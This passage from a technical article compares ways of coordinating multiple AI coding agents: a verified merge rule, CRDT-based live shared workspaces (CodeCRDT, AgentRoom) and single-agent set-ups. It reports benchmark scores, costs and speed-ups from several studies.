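The last two rows matter as much as the comparison with merging everything, because a single agent also solved every task. With Haiku 4.5, its input cost was about a quarter of the verified rule's, and its estimated time was about a third.

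On harder programs with five or ten modules, an older open-weight model never produced a fully correct program within three rounds. The programs failed 34.38 checks on average at the start. The verified rule still brought this down to 6.29, while merging everything brought it down only to 20.02.

The rule depends on the coordinator having two things that real projects often lack: checks that detect the fault, and a complete list of which modules affect the same check. In these experiments, the coordinator had hidden checks as well as those the agents could see. If the list omits a dependency, the rule can classify two conflicting changes as compatible.

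The rule also rejects changes that work only together, such as the catalogue's switch to euros and the matching change in billing, unless an integrator submits them as one change. A merge queue that tests one change at a time has the same limitation.

### Editing one copy live

Another approach replaces branches with a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure used in shared text editors. It combines simultaneous edits so that everyone ends up with the same text and nobody's typing is lost. CodeCRDT applied this to coding agents in 2025. Its agents coordinated by watching the shared code, without explicit claims. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) reports that CodeCRDT was up to 21% faster on some tasks and up to 39% slower on others.

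Cho and Lee's own system also merges edits character by character, usually within two seconds, and gives agents tools to claim a file, send a note to everyone and see who is working on what. The system rejects a second claim to the same file. An agent can still write to a file it hasn't claimed, but these writes appear in the log.

Textual conflicts disappear in such a workspace, but semantic ones remain. Cho and Lee point out that if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same place, both remain and the program no longer compiles. That error is at least visible. In the web shop, the agents write in different files, so live merging would combine code that uses cents with code that uses euros without reporting a conflict, just as Git does.

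A live workspace helps with stale code. When the catalogue agent switches `get_price` to euros, the billing agent sees the new version within seconds. A test that uses the real catalogue then fails, though one that uses a mock still passes. The agents also see each other's half-finished edits, so a test may fail only because another agent is in the middle of a change.

In the main experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to build a financial ledger, and a model scored the code from 0 to 1:

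| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agents in successive roles | 0.333 |
| Two agents in separate folders, later file wins | 0.456 |
| One agent | 0.544 |
| Two agents in a live workspace, no coordination | 0.575 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 |
| The same, with claims and notes | 0.669 |

Each average covers 6 to 32 runs. Much of the benefit came from agents giving up early less often. Across all tasks and three models, a single agent left little more than a stub in 31% of runs, compared with 5% for two agents.

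These results do not contradict Geng and Neubig's preference for separate worktrees, because Cho and Lee's separate folders had no Git merge. When both agents had written a file of the same name, the later file replaced the earlier one. The score also comes from a model that read the code, so it doesn't measure how many interface mismatches remained. The paper reports that quality declined with more than two agents. Claims alone, like locks, leave no record of finished work.

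### When one agent is enough

An agent that writes both sides of an interface can make a wrong assumption, but it will usually make the same one on both sides. In the studies by Khatua and colleagues and by Mediratta and colleagues, one agent with both tasks beat two equal partners working in parallel, unless the partners had help such as each other's task descriptions or enforced rules. This held for every model that could do a fair share of the tasks. On the three-module programs, using a single agent was also much cheaper than the verified merge rule. For two small tasks that share an interface, the evidence favours using one agent, or two in turn if different people assigned the tasks.

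A single agent eventually runs out of time or attention. When Geng and Neubig raised a single agent's step limit from 100 to 200, scores barely improved, and Sonnet 4.5's score on the research papers fell. Likewise, in the comparison of 354 tasks with and without subagents, subagents hurt performance on smaller tasks but helped on larger ones.

Li, Demidovich and Richtárik measured the gain in speed on tasks that divide cleanly. They gave Haiku 4.5 programs with 4 to 32 modules, each with five bugs and an explicit interface contract. Every method solved every program it attempted, and the agents' changes never conflicted. The researchers estimated completion times from the length of the agents' calls, assuming that parallel calls start together:

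| Modules | One agent | Parallel agents | Speed-up if each round of checks takes five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 min | 3.5 min | 0.67 |
| 8 | 4.2 min | 2.9 min | 0.79 |
| 16 | 9.2 min | 4.5 min | 0.91 |
| 32 | 15.3 min | 4.1 min | 1.32 |

The times in the middle columns assume that checks take no time. Under that assumption, parallel agents finished the largest programs almost four times as fast as one agent, for about twice the input cost. With five-minute checks, they were slower than one agent on everything except the largest programs. A project with a slow test suite therefore needs more separable work before parallel agents save time.

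The three-component web shop is too small for this. A shop that needs connections to 32 different banks comes closer, if every connection implements the same finished `charge` function, with its unit written down. The agents would have little to discuss, and the integrator could run one test purchase against every bank's test account.
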